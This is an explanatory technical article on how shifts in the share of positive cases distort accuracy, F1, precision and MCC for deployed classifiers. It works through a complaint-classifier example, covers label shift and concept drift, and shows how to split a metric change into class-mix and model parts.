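# How changes in the share of positive cases distort the measured accuracy of deployed classifiers

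## How accuracy depends on the share of positive cases

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A binary classifier has a positive class, usually the thing someone wants to find (a fraudulent payment, a diseased patient, a complaint among customer messages), and a negative class for everything else. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and flag the case as positive if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Developers train a classifier on past cases whose true class, or label, they know. Deployment begins when an organisation runs the classifier on new cases and acts on the results.

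Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a classifier, is the fraction of cases in which the predicted class matches the true one. Developers compute it once on a test set before deployment, and teams then compute it over windows of time as new cases arrive. *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation* (Shankar, Herman and Parameswaran, 2022) describes two common types of window. A cumulative window includes every case since launch, and a sliding window includes only the most recent cases or days. Suppose accuracy has stood at 0.84 for 300 days and then drops to 0.78 for a week, with the same number of cases each day. By the end of that week, accuracy over a seven-day sliding window is 0.78, while cumulative accuracy has fallen only from 0.840 to 0.839.

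Organisations track the accuracy of deployed models over long periods. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, with accuracy as one of six metrics. It analysed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 separately to distinguish slow changes in medical practice from the shock of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this kind of monitoring comes down to two recurring questions: whether performance has declined, and which of the observed changes affect it enough to be worth repairing. Accuracy is a reliable measure of decline only while the share of positive cases stays the same.

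### The confusion matrix and the accuracy formula

Every prediction of a binary classifier falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix.

| | Flagged as positive | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Truly negative | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Let N be the total number of cases in the window. Three ratios follow from the four counts:

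- class prior: p = (TP + FN) / N, the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true positives that the classifier flags
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged

Medical writers call the class prior "prevalence" and recall "sensitivity". In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) point out that the prior, recall, specificity and N are enough to rebuild all four cells of the confusion matrix. They work on models that predict, for instance, whether a chemical compound is toxic. They treat the prior and N as properties of the test set, and recall and specificity as properties of the model.

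Their derivation of accuracy takes a few lines. The window holds p × N positive cases, and the classifier gets a fraction of them right equal to its recall, so TP = recall × p × N. It holds (1 − p) × N negative cases, so TN = specificity × (1 − p) × N. Accuracy is (TP + TN) / N, and N cancels:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

The formula is the opening equation of Weiss and Provost's *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2003), a study of how to compose a training set. It makes accuracy an average of the two per-class rates, weighted by the class shares in the window, which do not depend on the model. With more than two classes, accuracy is still the sum of each class's share multiplied by its recall.

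Collecting the terms in p gives a more useful form:

accuracy = specificity + p × (recall − specificity)

For a model with fixed rates this is a straight line in p. It starts at the specificity when there are no positives and ends at the recall when there is nothing else. Guesné and colleagues plot it for a recall of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.89, where accuracy slides from 0.89 down to 0.71 and every ten-point rise in the share of positives costs 1.8 points. Between any two windows in which the rates are the same,

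change in accuracy = change in p × (recall − specificity)

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) get the same factor, recall minus specificity, by differentiating accuracy with respect to the share of positive cases.

If the model is equally accurate on both classes, a change in the share of positives, p, does not by itself affect overall accuracy. If the model is more accurate on positives, overall accuracy rises with p, and if it is more accurate on negatives, overall accuracy falls as p rises, so a shortage of positives makes the model look better. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy rates on the two classes, so it must lie between them. If it moves outside the range set by those rates in the reference window by more than sampling noise, a change in the mix cannot be the whole explanation.

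The gap between a classifier's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases depends partly on its training data. Weiss and Provost note that a classifier trained on data in which one class is over-represented is more accurate on that class, unless someone corrects its probability estimates. Teams often rebalance training data on purpose, so a sizeable gap is not unusual.

Recall and specificity need not change when p does. Recall is a fraction of the positive cases only, so adding a thousand negatives to the window changes neither its numerator nor its denominator. Likewise, adding positives does not change specificity. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) states that both rates would stay the same under an intervention that changed only the ratio of positives to negatives. This is a strong condition, because the positives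 in the new window must be the same sort of positives as before, and likewise the negatives.

### Falling accuracy with an unchanged model

Suppose a company uses a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 to flag complaints among incoming customer messages. In the reference window, a faulty product is on the market and 70 percent of messages are complaints. The company then fixes the fault, and the share falls to 40 percent in the current window. Complaints and other messages each read the same as before. The counts for 1,000 messages in each window are as follows.

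| | Reference window (p = 0.70) | Current window (p = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged (TP) | 630 | 360 |
| Complaints missed (FN) | 70 | 40 |
| Other messages left unflagged (TN) | 210 | 420 |
| Other messages flagged (FP) | 90 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Accuracy has dropped by six points, which is the change in p (−0.30) times the gap between the rates (0.20). The model and its accuracy on each class have not changed, but a larger share of the messages now belongs to the class it classifies less accurately.

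The drop in accuracy still has practical effects that may well be worth acting on. For every 1,000 messages, the staff who handle the flagged ones now get 180 false alarms instead of 90, and total errors have risen from 160 to 220. But a search for a bug or a change in how customers write would find nothing. The model has not decayed, so decay is not a valid reason to retrain it.

### Rising accuracy with a worse model

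Accuracy can also rise while a classifier gets worse, so the decline may go unnoticed. Suppose a different model has a constant specificity of 0.95. In the reference window, 20 percent of cases are positive and recall is 0.60, so accuracy is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.88. Later, only 5 percent of cases are positive and recall has fallen to 0.40, but accuracy has risen to 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9225.

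A dashboard would show this as a four-point improvement in accuracy, even though the model's recall has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. Positives make up only 5% of cases in the current window, so the 20-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by just one point, and the additional negatives, which the model handles well, more than make up for it. At that share of positives, a program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.95, higher than the model's.

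Guesné and colleagues constructed a similar case from synthetic data. From a test set with 90 percent positives to one with 60 percent, recall and specificity both fell while accuracy rose. In another of their synthetic cases, the share of positives changes because the modellers filter the data, without any change in the outside world. A model has a recall of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.85 on 2,000 compounds, 60 percent of them positive. The modellers then discard the 1,000 compounds on which the model is unfit to give a prediction. On the remaining compounds, 90 percent of which are positive, recall rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89. Yet the accuracy calculated from these figures falls from 0.748 to 0.728.

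A change in accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the model has got worse or the share of positive cases has changed. Shankar and colleagues warn of this in their study of New York taxi tips, and Prati and de Faria add that the standard drift detectors that track a model's error rate have the same problem, because the error rate is one minus accuracy. Other composite scores also change with the share of positive cases, including F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive).

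### Label shift, covariate shift and concept drift

The accuracy formula isolates the effect of p only if the per-class rates stay fixed, which depends on what has changed in the incoming cases. Write x for the input (the text of a message, an X-ray image) and y for its label. The distribution of cases, P(x, y), can be factored as either P(y) × P(x | y) or P(x) × P(y | x). Researchers name the kinds of change after the factor that changes.

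**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. By January there is an outbreak and the detector flags 5 percent of patients, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in either month. Lipton and colleagues also prove the result behind the constant-rate formula. A fixed classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the distribution of outputs within each class does too, and recall and specificity are unchanged.

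**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the relation from picture to label holds, but the model may fail badly because cartoon cats don't look like the cats in its training set. The per-class rates can therefore change.

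**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a government rewriting its tax law, after which a return may not be compliant even if an identical one was compliant last year. A model trained under the old law will misjudge such returns, however common they are.

Whether to expect label shift or covariate shift depends largely on the direction of causation. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, report an older classification in which label shift can occur only where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift only where the features determine the label. This is useful for a first guess. In the complaint classifier, the label seems to produce the features, since a customer writes the message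 because of a grievance. *Characterizing Concept Drift* questions how far this classification can be relied on, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the class, some are effects of it and others merely share a cause with it. This is a good objection. In a loan default model, for example, income plausibly affects the outcome, whereas a run of late payments may be an early effect of the same financial trouble that leads to default. Causal reasoning can therefore suggest label shift, but data are needed to confirm it.

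### Why many definitions of concept drift include label shift

The three kinds look cleanly separate, but label shift also changes P(y | x). Bayes' rule, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) writes it, is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed, so P(y | x) generally changes too. The effect is easiest to follow in odds. The odds that a given input is positive are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases, times the ratio of that input's frequency among positives to its frequency among negatives.

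Suppose a phrase is half as common in complaints as in other messages. When 70 percent of messages are complaints, the odds that a message with this phrase is a complaint are 7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6, a probability of 0.54. When the share falls to 40 percent, the odds are 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25. The phrase is as common as before within each class, but the better guess has changed from "complaint" to "not a complaint". Souza and colleagues note more generally that where the classes overlap, a classifier learns the most common class in each region of inputs, and a change in class shares can alter which class that is. A model can therefore keep its recall and specificity but no longer be the best model for the current mix.

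The exception is a problem without overlap between the classes, where the input fully determines the label. P(y | x) is then 0 or 1 regardless of the prior, and label shift and covariate shift can hold at the same time. *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls this case degenerate.

Papers define concept drift differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* uses the term "class drift" for any change in P(y | x) over time and lists "real concept drift" and "prior probability shift", another name for label shift, as common names for it. By that definition, the company that fixed its faulty product is experiencing concept drift. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) as concept drift, including covariate shift. A detector built to either definition is working correctly when it raises an alarm over a change in p alone.

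A narrower definition of concept drift is more useful for explaining why a metric changed. In this sense, concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels that a new class prior alone does not explain. Where labels produce inputs, that means a change in P(x | y). For example, it would be concept drift if customers began to phrase their complaints politely and the classifier labeled them as ordinary questions, but not if the share of complaints simply fell from 70 to 40 percent.

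## Choosing what to monitor: accuracy, F1 or a separate rate for each class

Accuracy changes with the share of positive cases, so many guides advise teams to use F1 instead when one class is rare. Google's machine learning course calls F1 "preferable to accuracy for class-imbalanced datasets". *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also recommends it for such datasets, because F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. For monitoring, Shankar and colleagues suggest that F1 might be a better choice than accuracy when the class shares change between windows.

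The advice to use F1 is good for judging a model on one data set with few positives. It is much weaker for comparing time windows, because F1 also depends on the share of positives, often more strongly than accuracy does.

### The case for F1

F1 is defined as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). When 5 percent of cases are positive, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.95 but an F1 of 0, because it has no true positives. Anyone looking for fraud or disease would rightly prefer F1 here.

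F1 also shows the decline in recall that accuracy did not show in the earlier example. As positives became rarer, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.34, a drop large enough to concern a team.

The alarm would be justified, but the size of the drop is misleading. If recall had stayed at 0.60, F1 would still have fallen from 0.67 to 0.47, only because positives became rarer. In that case, a team could not tell from F1 alone that the model was as good as before.

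F1 is also a poor guide when positives are common. In the reference window of the complaint classifier, 70 percent of messages are complaints. A program that flags every message has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.70, so its F1 is 0.82. The real classifier scores 0.89, which looks like a small improvement over no classifier. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which concerns language models that grade the output of other models, attributes this weakness to the fact that F1 ignores true negatives. A model that does badly on negatives can therefore still score well if it does well on positives.

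### Precision and F1 as functions of the class prior

The earlier derivation of accuracy gave TP = recall × p × N, and the same reasoning gives FP = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N. Substituting both counts into the definitions of precision and F1 cancels N and leaves

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

F1 = 2 × p × recall / [p × (1 + recall) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

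Precision is easier to follow as odds. The odds that a flagged case is truly positive are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), times recall / (1 − specificity). For the complaint classifier, recall / (1 − specificity) is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. At p = 0.70 the odds are 7/3 × 3 = 7, a precision of 0.875. At p = 0.40 they are 2/3 × 3 = 2, a precision of 0.67. Staff now find that one in three flagged messages is not a complaint, up from one in eight.

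F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.77 because precision falls. This 12-point drop is twice the six-point drop in accuracy, although the model has not changed. A team that had switched from accuracy to F1 to avoid being misled by the class mix would have seen a larger false sign that the model had got worse.

Prati and de Faria differentiate the F1 formula with respect to p, the share of positive cases, and get 2 × recall × (1 − specificity) / D², where D is the denominator of F1.

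If recall and specificity stay fixed, F1 falls as positives become rarer for any classifier that catches some positives and raises some false alarms (specificity below 1). This happens even when recall equals specificity, where accuracy stays constant.

The slope also gets much steeper as positives become rare, because D shrinks. For the complaint classifier, a one-point fall in p lowers F1 by 0.27 points at p = 0.70, 0.61 points at p = 0.40 and 3.7 points at p = 0.05. It lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in each case. So F1 is most sensitive to the class mix when positives are rare, which is when the guides recommend using it.

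Whether F1 rises or falls depends on which class is called positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that F1 changes when the two labels are swapped. If the company had defined "not a complaint" as the positive class, F1 would have risen from 0.72 to 0.79 between the same two windows. Macro-F1, the average of the two versions, removes the arbitrary choice but still falls from 0.81 to 0.78. *Balanced Accuracy* points out that, in general, both F1 scores depend on the prior, so their average does too.

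### Experiments on F1 and the class prior

Prati and de Faria tested the effect on simulated data, where they could change the share of positives and nothing else. Their simulated classifier had a recall and a specificity of 0.85. In each of 200 runs with different random draws, they cut the share of positives from 0.50 to 0.05 halfway through. Average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, while accuracy, recall and specificity stayed within 0.01 of their starting values.

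Accuracy stayed level in this experiment only because recall and specificity were equal. With the complaint model's rates, it would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.71 over the same change in p. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about F1, but it does not show that accuracy is safe to monitor.

For comparison, they simulated a real change in the relation between inputs and labels by moving the boundary in the rule that generates the labels and leaving the classifier unchanged. F1 fell by 0.60, accuracy by 0.24 and specificity by 0.26, while recall did not change. Someone monitoring only F1 would have seen a drop of 0.49 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, and could not have told that only the second required repairing the model. Specificity distinguishes the two cases. Moving the boundary also cut the share of positives from 0.32 to 0.08, so the change in class mix caused part of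 the second drop in F1.

Prati and de Faria also tested the metrics on real data, which are messier. They trained a decision tree on the first 20,000 half-hourly records from an electricity market and ran it unchanged on the remaining 25,312. They then measured how closely each metric followed the share of positives over time.

| Metric | Correlation with p | Size of correlation expected by chance |
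|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.55 | up to 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 | up to 0.14 |
| Recall | 0.11 | up to 0.15 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | up to 0.18 |

The last column is needed because two slowly drifting series often correlate even if they are unrelated. To estimate how strongly, the researchers shifted the series for p in time, so that it no longer lined up with the metric, and recalculated the correlation many times. The correlations for F1 and accuracy are far outside the resulting range, while those for recall and specificity are inside it.

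These results come from one stream and one model, and the inputs within each class also drifted, so recall and specificity could still be weakly related to p despite their small correlations. But the contrast with F1 and accuracy is large. The contrast was weaker for a version of the tree that kept learning from new records, where the correlation with p was 0.32 for F1, 0.17 for recall and −0.08 for accuracy. A model that keeps learning adapts to the recent class mix, so its recall can change with p even though a fixed model's recall does not depend on p.

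### Comparing two models by F1

Teams also use F1 to choose between models, for instance when deciding whether to replace the one in service. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, showed that a change in the share of positives can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1, because it changes each score by a different amount.

The share of complaints can change which of two models has the higher F1, even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose a rival to the complaint classifier has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses more complaints but raises far fewer false alarms. When 40 percent of messages are complaints, the existing classifier has an F1 of 0.77 and the rival 0.72. When 5 percent are, the existing classifier has 0.24 and the rival 0.47. Their F1 scores are equal when about 31 percent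 of messages are complaints.

Such a reversal can be legitimate, because a model that raises fewer false alarms may well be the better one to use when complaints are rare. It can mislead when the share of positives in the test set differs from the share in service, or when a report omits the share. Brabec and colleagues warn that an author could pick the share at which a favoured method wins. They recommend plotting F1 against p for each model instead of reporting a single value in a table. They found the same reversal in the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. Many people expect that area to be more stable than F1 because it does not depend on a single threshold.

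When the class shares differ between two data sets, a fixed threshold can make one model look better than another that separates the classes equally well. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a method for making predictions from tables of data on populations unlike the one used for training. In the diabetes data, positives were more common in the new population. At a threshold of 0.5, the method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089 over a baseline, with a confidence interval well clear of zero. The gain disappeared once the researchers tuned the baseline's threshold on the original data. The method separated the classes no better than the baseline. It flagged a different number of cases, which raised F1 in a population with more positives. The area under the ROC curve, which compares the two models across all thresholds, showed no change.

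### Metrics that resist a change in the class prior

Several other metrics are candidates for a monitoring dashboard. The table shows their values for the complaint classifier.

| Metric | Reference window (p = 0.70) | Current window (p = 0.40) | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 | a worse model, if the mix moves the other way |
| Precision | 0.875 | 0.67 | missed positives |
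| F1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | poor performance on negatives |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.61 | 0.59 | which class the errors fall on |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | a loss on one class offset by a gain on the other |
| F1 recalculated at p = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | the number of false alarms at the real p |
| Area under the ROC curve | same in both | same in both | a threshold in the wrong place |
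| Recall and specificity | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.70 | the total number of errors |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity. It equals the accuracy the model would have if half the cases were positive, so it does not change with p. With more than two classes it becomes macro recall, the average recall across classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) compares macro recall with accuracy, macro precision, several versions of F1, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews coefficient, and finds that only macro recall is unaffected by the class shares.

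The average can hide large differences in the rates for individual classes. If the complaint classifier's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.75 and its specificity rose from 0.70 to 0.85, balanced accuracy would still be 0.80, but the company would miss two and a half times as many complaints. Opitz gives a real case from a 2017 competition in classifying the sentiment of tweets, which the organisers judged by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88, 51 and 65 percent on the three classes, while the fifth-place system had 70, 64 and 67 percent. The winner's average was only about one point higher, and someone who did not know which sentiments would be common might reasonably prefer the fifth-place system.

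Balanced accuracy gives both classes the same weight, however rare one of them is. Suppose 2 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent. A one-point loss of specificity lowers balanced accuracy by half a point, which few people would notice, but it adds about ten false alarms per 1,000 payments, or five for every real fraud.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted labels when both are coded as 0 and 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0. *SoftMCC* (2026) summarises a body of work, much of it by Chicco and Jurman, that promotes MCC over accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy for unbalanced classes, since it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, writes it as a function of the prior and the two rates:

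MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) / √(A × B)

where A = recall × p / (1 − p) + 1 − specificity, and B = specificity × (1 − p) / p + 1 − recall.

For the complaint classifier, MCC moves only from 0.61 to 0.59, partly because the two windows happen to lie on either side of its peak. For these rates, MCC reaches its maximum of 0.62 when about 60 percent of cases are positive. It falls much further when positives are rare, to 0.28 at p = 0.05 and 0.13 at p = 0.01.

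*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found a similar problem when using MCC to choose a threshold. As positives fell from one case in a hundred to one in a million, the threshold that maximised MCC rose from 0.53 to 0.99 in one simulated setting, and the best threshold for F1 moved almost identically. Opitz adds that MCC can sometimes rise when the classifier makes an additional error, which is a drawback in a metric meant to detect decline.

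**The area under the ROC curve** measures how well the scores separate the two classes. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Label shift does not change this area, because it depends only on the distribution of scores within each class.

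The weakness of the area under the ROC curve is that it covers thresholds a deployed classifier never uses. *Performance metrics in machine learning* notes that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the area unchanged. If a software update halved every score while the threshold stayed at 0.5, the complaint classifier would stop flagging anything. Its recall would fall to 0, but the area would not change. Brabec and colleagues also object that much of the area can come from parts of the curve where the false positive rate is too high for practical use.

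Li resampled the records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45 percent of whom reoffended, into 156 data sets with between 8 and 83 percent positives. On each data set, Li trained five types of model to predict reoffending and compared them on 18 metrics. The three versions of F-score rose steadily with the share of positives, while the area under the ROC curve barely changed. The ranking of the models by area was also the most stable. Each model's rank by F1 was less stable than its rank by accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the usual advice to prefer F1 when classes are imbalanced.

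But Li retrained the models at each share of positives. At the lowest share, their recall fell almost to 0, because a model trained on few positives seldom flags anything at a threshold of 0.5. Even balanced accuracy varied for that reason. The study shows what happens when a team builds a new model for each population, but it shows less about a fixed deployed model, whose recall and specificity would have stayed the same under label shift.

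### Recalculating F1 at a fixed prior

A team that has to report F1, perhaps because a contract specifies it, can calculate what F1 would be at an agreed share of positives. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues call this calibrated F1 in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019). The term is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. They work on payment fraud, where the share of positives can change tenfold from one day to the next. In their data, the share of fraud and the area under a fraud detector's precision-recall curve both fell over time, and those two trends alone could not show whether the detector had got worse.

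Their method multiplies the number of false positives by a weight,

w = p × (1 − p₀) / [p₀ × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of positives in the window and p₀ is the agreed reference share. Calibrated F1 is then 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN). In the complaint example with p₀ = 0.5, the weight is 7/3 in the reference window, so the 90 false positives count as 210. In the current window it is 2/3, so the 180 false positives count as 120. Precision comes to 0.75 in both windows and F1 to 0.82.

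Siblini and colleagues tested calibrated F1 on synthetic data with a million cases per setting. When they lowered only the share of positives, from 0.5 to 0.001, ordinary F1 fell sharply and calibrated F1 stayed level. When they made the classes gradually harder to separate while varying the share of positives at random, calibrated F1 declined smoothly and ordinary F1 fluctuated. Calibrated F1 therefore suits monitoring because it removes the effect of the class mix but still falls when the model performs worse.

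A reference share of p₀ = 0.5 is convenient, but it gives false positives almost no weight if positives are rare in practice. For example, if a fraud detector has a recall of 0.80 and 0.2 percent of payments are fraudulent, a drop in specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the number of false alarms. This lowers F1 from 0.24 to 0.14 at the real share of positives, but only from 0.884 to 0.879 at p₀ = 0.5.

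Siblini and colleagues therefore recommend a realistic p₀ for monitoring, such as the historical average of p. They also compared how metrics rank models on hundreds of public data sets. On the four with fewer than 1 percent positives, calibrated metrics with p₀ = 0.5 ranked models more like the area under the ROC curve than like the original metrics they were meant to replace. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used calibrated F1 to match features inside a language model to topic labels with very different frequencies. The quality of the matches also depended heavily on p₀, and they settled on 0.001.

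An older way to do this is to resample the test set, usually by discarding negatives until the share of positives matches the field. Brabec and colleagues advise against it. They used an image classifier to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, in a standard collection where 1 picture in 1,000 shows one. To estimate precision at a share of 1 in 100, they discarded negatives at random until 5,000 pictures were left, and repeated this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves differed considerably because each depended on which hard negatives remained. Putting the rates from the full collection into the precision formula with p = 0.01 uses all the data and gives one answer.

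The formula is only as accurate as the rates that go into it, and at low p the main source of error is the false positive rate. In an example from Brabec and colleagues, a classifier has a recall of 0.60 ± 0.06 and a false positive rate of 0.001. With 10,000 negatives in the test set, that false positive rate is based on only ten false positives. If its margin of error is 0.0005, then when about 0.15 percent of cases are positive, the precision could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66. A margin of 0.0001 would bring the uncertainty down to about a tenth at most. Reducing the margin requires more negatives, so discarding them makes the estimate less certain.

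### What to put on the dashboard

The best basis for monitoring is the class prior p, recall and specificity, each tracked separately with the number of cases behind it. Every threshold-based metric in the table above can be calculated from these three, but they can't be recovered from any single score in it. Opitz notes that recalls from one data set can be used to estimate precision in another with different class shares, but old precision scores can't be used to recover recall. If p changes and both rates hold, the class mix has changed but the model probably hasn't. If either rate changes by more than noise, the class mix alone can't explain it.

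The dashboard should show the counts because a recall of 0.60 measured on ten positives is much less precise than one measured on a thousand. In the simulation by Prati and de Faria, the spread of measured recall between runs more than tripled when the share of positives fell to 0.05, although the true recall was constant.

Shankar and colleagues similarly advise tracking the share of each class over sliding windows, and tracking precision and recall alongside accuracy when the classes are very unbalanced. Precision is useful to the people who handle the flagged cases, but specificity is better for diagnosis because precision changes with p. A change in precision, like a change in accuracy, could therefore come from the classifier or from a change in p.

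Recall over a long window averages over all the positives in it, so periods with many positives count for more. Suppose two weeks have the same number of cases. In the first, half the cases are positive and recall is 0.75, and in the second, an eighth are positive and recall is 0.50. Recall over the two weeks is 0.70, much closer to the first week's figure than to the current 0.50. Prati and de Faria describe this effect for any metric that accumulates counts over time. A shorter window reduces the effect but contains fewer positives.

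With more than two classes, the equivalent of recall and specificity is the full set of rows of the confusion matrix, which give the share of each true class that the model assigns to each label. Treating each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative gives a specificity that depends on the mix of the other classes. Prati and de Faria give an example with classes A, B and C, in which the model mistakes a quarter of the C cases for A and never mistakes B for A. Half of all cases are A throughout, but the share of C rises from 25 to 37.5 percent and the share of B falls by the same amount. Specificity for A drops from 0.875 to 0.81 and F1 for A from 0.80 to 0.77, although the model, the share of A and the rows of the confusion matrix have not changed.

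One more metric should reflect what errors cost. The prior and the two rates help to explain a change, but they do not show whether it matters. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of medical image classifiers, found that F1 and MCC give unreliable estimates of performance when the share of positives changes, and recommends expected cost as the default metric. Per case, it is

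expected cost = p × (1 − recall) × cost of a missed positive + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Expected cost should depend on p, because the harm a model does depends on how many cases of each kind it classifies. The study itself concedes that metrics that vary with the class prior can reflect clinical interests much better than those that don't. The relative cost of the two errors is enough, without exact sums of money. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) expresses it as a single number between 0 and 1, which also determines where to set the threshold. F1 also implies a trade-off between the two errors, but nobody has chosen it, and *Performance metrics in machine learning* found that the threshold that maximises F1 differs from the one that minimises cost.

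The complaint classifier shows why this last metric is useful. Between the two windows, missed complaints per 1,000 messages fall from 70 to 40 and false alarms rise from 90 to 180. If the two errors cost the same, the company is worse off, as the fall in accuracy suggests. If a missed complaint costs five times as much as a false alarm, the total cost falls from 440 units to 380, even though accuracy, precision and F1 have all dropped. The company breaks even when a missed complaint costs three times as much as a false alarm.

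## Splitting a change in a metric between the class shares and the model

A dashboard that tracks the class prior, recall and specificity shows which of them has changed. Often more than one changes at once, and a fall in accuracy then has to be split into the part due to the class mix and the part due to the model. If every case in both time periods being compared has a label, simple arithmetic is enough to do this.

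### The calculation for two labelled windows

Suppose the complaint classifier's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.85 while the share of complaints fell from 70 to 40 percent. Its specificity stayed at 0.70. Accuracy in the current window is then 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.76, which is 0.08 below the 0.84 of the reference window.

The split takes three steps:

1. Compute p, recall and specificity in both windows.
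2. Put the new p and the old recall and specificity into the formula for the metric. This gives the value the metric would have had if only the class mix had changed.
3. Subtract the metric's old value from that result to get the mix part of the change. Subtract that result from the metric's new value to get the model part.

Here step 2 gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.78. The mix part is 0.78 − 0.84 = −0.06, and the model part is 0.76 − 0.78 = −0.02. Errors per 1,000 messages rose from 160 to 240. Of the 80 extra errors, 60 would have occurred even with the old recall, and the other 20 are complaints that the classifier would have caught before.

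Step 2 amounts to reweighting the reference window. Each complaint in it counts 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57 times, and each other message counts 0.60 / 0.30 = 2 times. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that label shift always holds in data reweighted like this, because the weights leave the distribution of cases within each class unchanged. The reweighted window therefore shows exactly what a change in class shares alone would have done. Reweighting also works for metrics that have no simple formula in p and the two rates, such as the average error of the scores.

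The "model part" covers anything that changes recall or specificity, whether that is a software update, a moved threshold or a change in how customers write. Prati and de Faria note that if a model keeps learning after deployment, this part combines drift in the cases with the effect of the model's own updates.

With more than two classes, the split should use the rows of the confusion matrix. In Prati and de Faria's three-class example, class C became more common at the expense of class B, while the model stayed the same. A split based on class A's recall and specificity still attributed the whole fall in A's F1 to the model. When they used the rows instead, the model part was zero.

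### Order and the interaction term

The three steps change the class mix first and the rates afterwards. The reverse order is equally valid and combines the old p with the new rates, which gives an intermediate value of 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.805. The total change is the same in either order, but the amounts attributed to the class mix and to the rates differ.

| Method | Mix part | Model part |
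|---|---|---|
| Change the class mix first | −0.060 | −0.020 |
| Change the rates first | −0.045 | −0.035 |
| Midpoint | −0.0525 | −0.0275 |

The parts differ because the effect of each change depends on the other. A five-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by 3.5 points when 70 percent of messages are complaints, but by only 2 points when 40 percent are. The fall in p lowers accuracy by 0.30 times the gap between recall and specificity, which was 0.20 before recall fell and 0.15 afterwards.

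The discrepancy between the two orders is the interaction term:

interaction = change in p × (change in recall − change in specificity) = −0.30 × −0.05 = +0.015

Starting from the reference window, the new mix alone would have lowered accuracy by 0.06 and the new recall alone by 0.035, for a total of 0.095. Accuracy actually fell by 0.08, because recall got worse on a class that had also become rarer. The midpoint method splits this interaction of 0.015 equally between the two parts. It multiplies the change in p by the average gap between the rates (0.175) and the change in recall by the average p (0.55).

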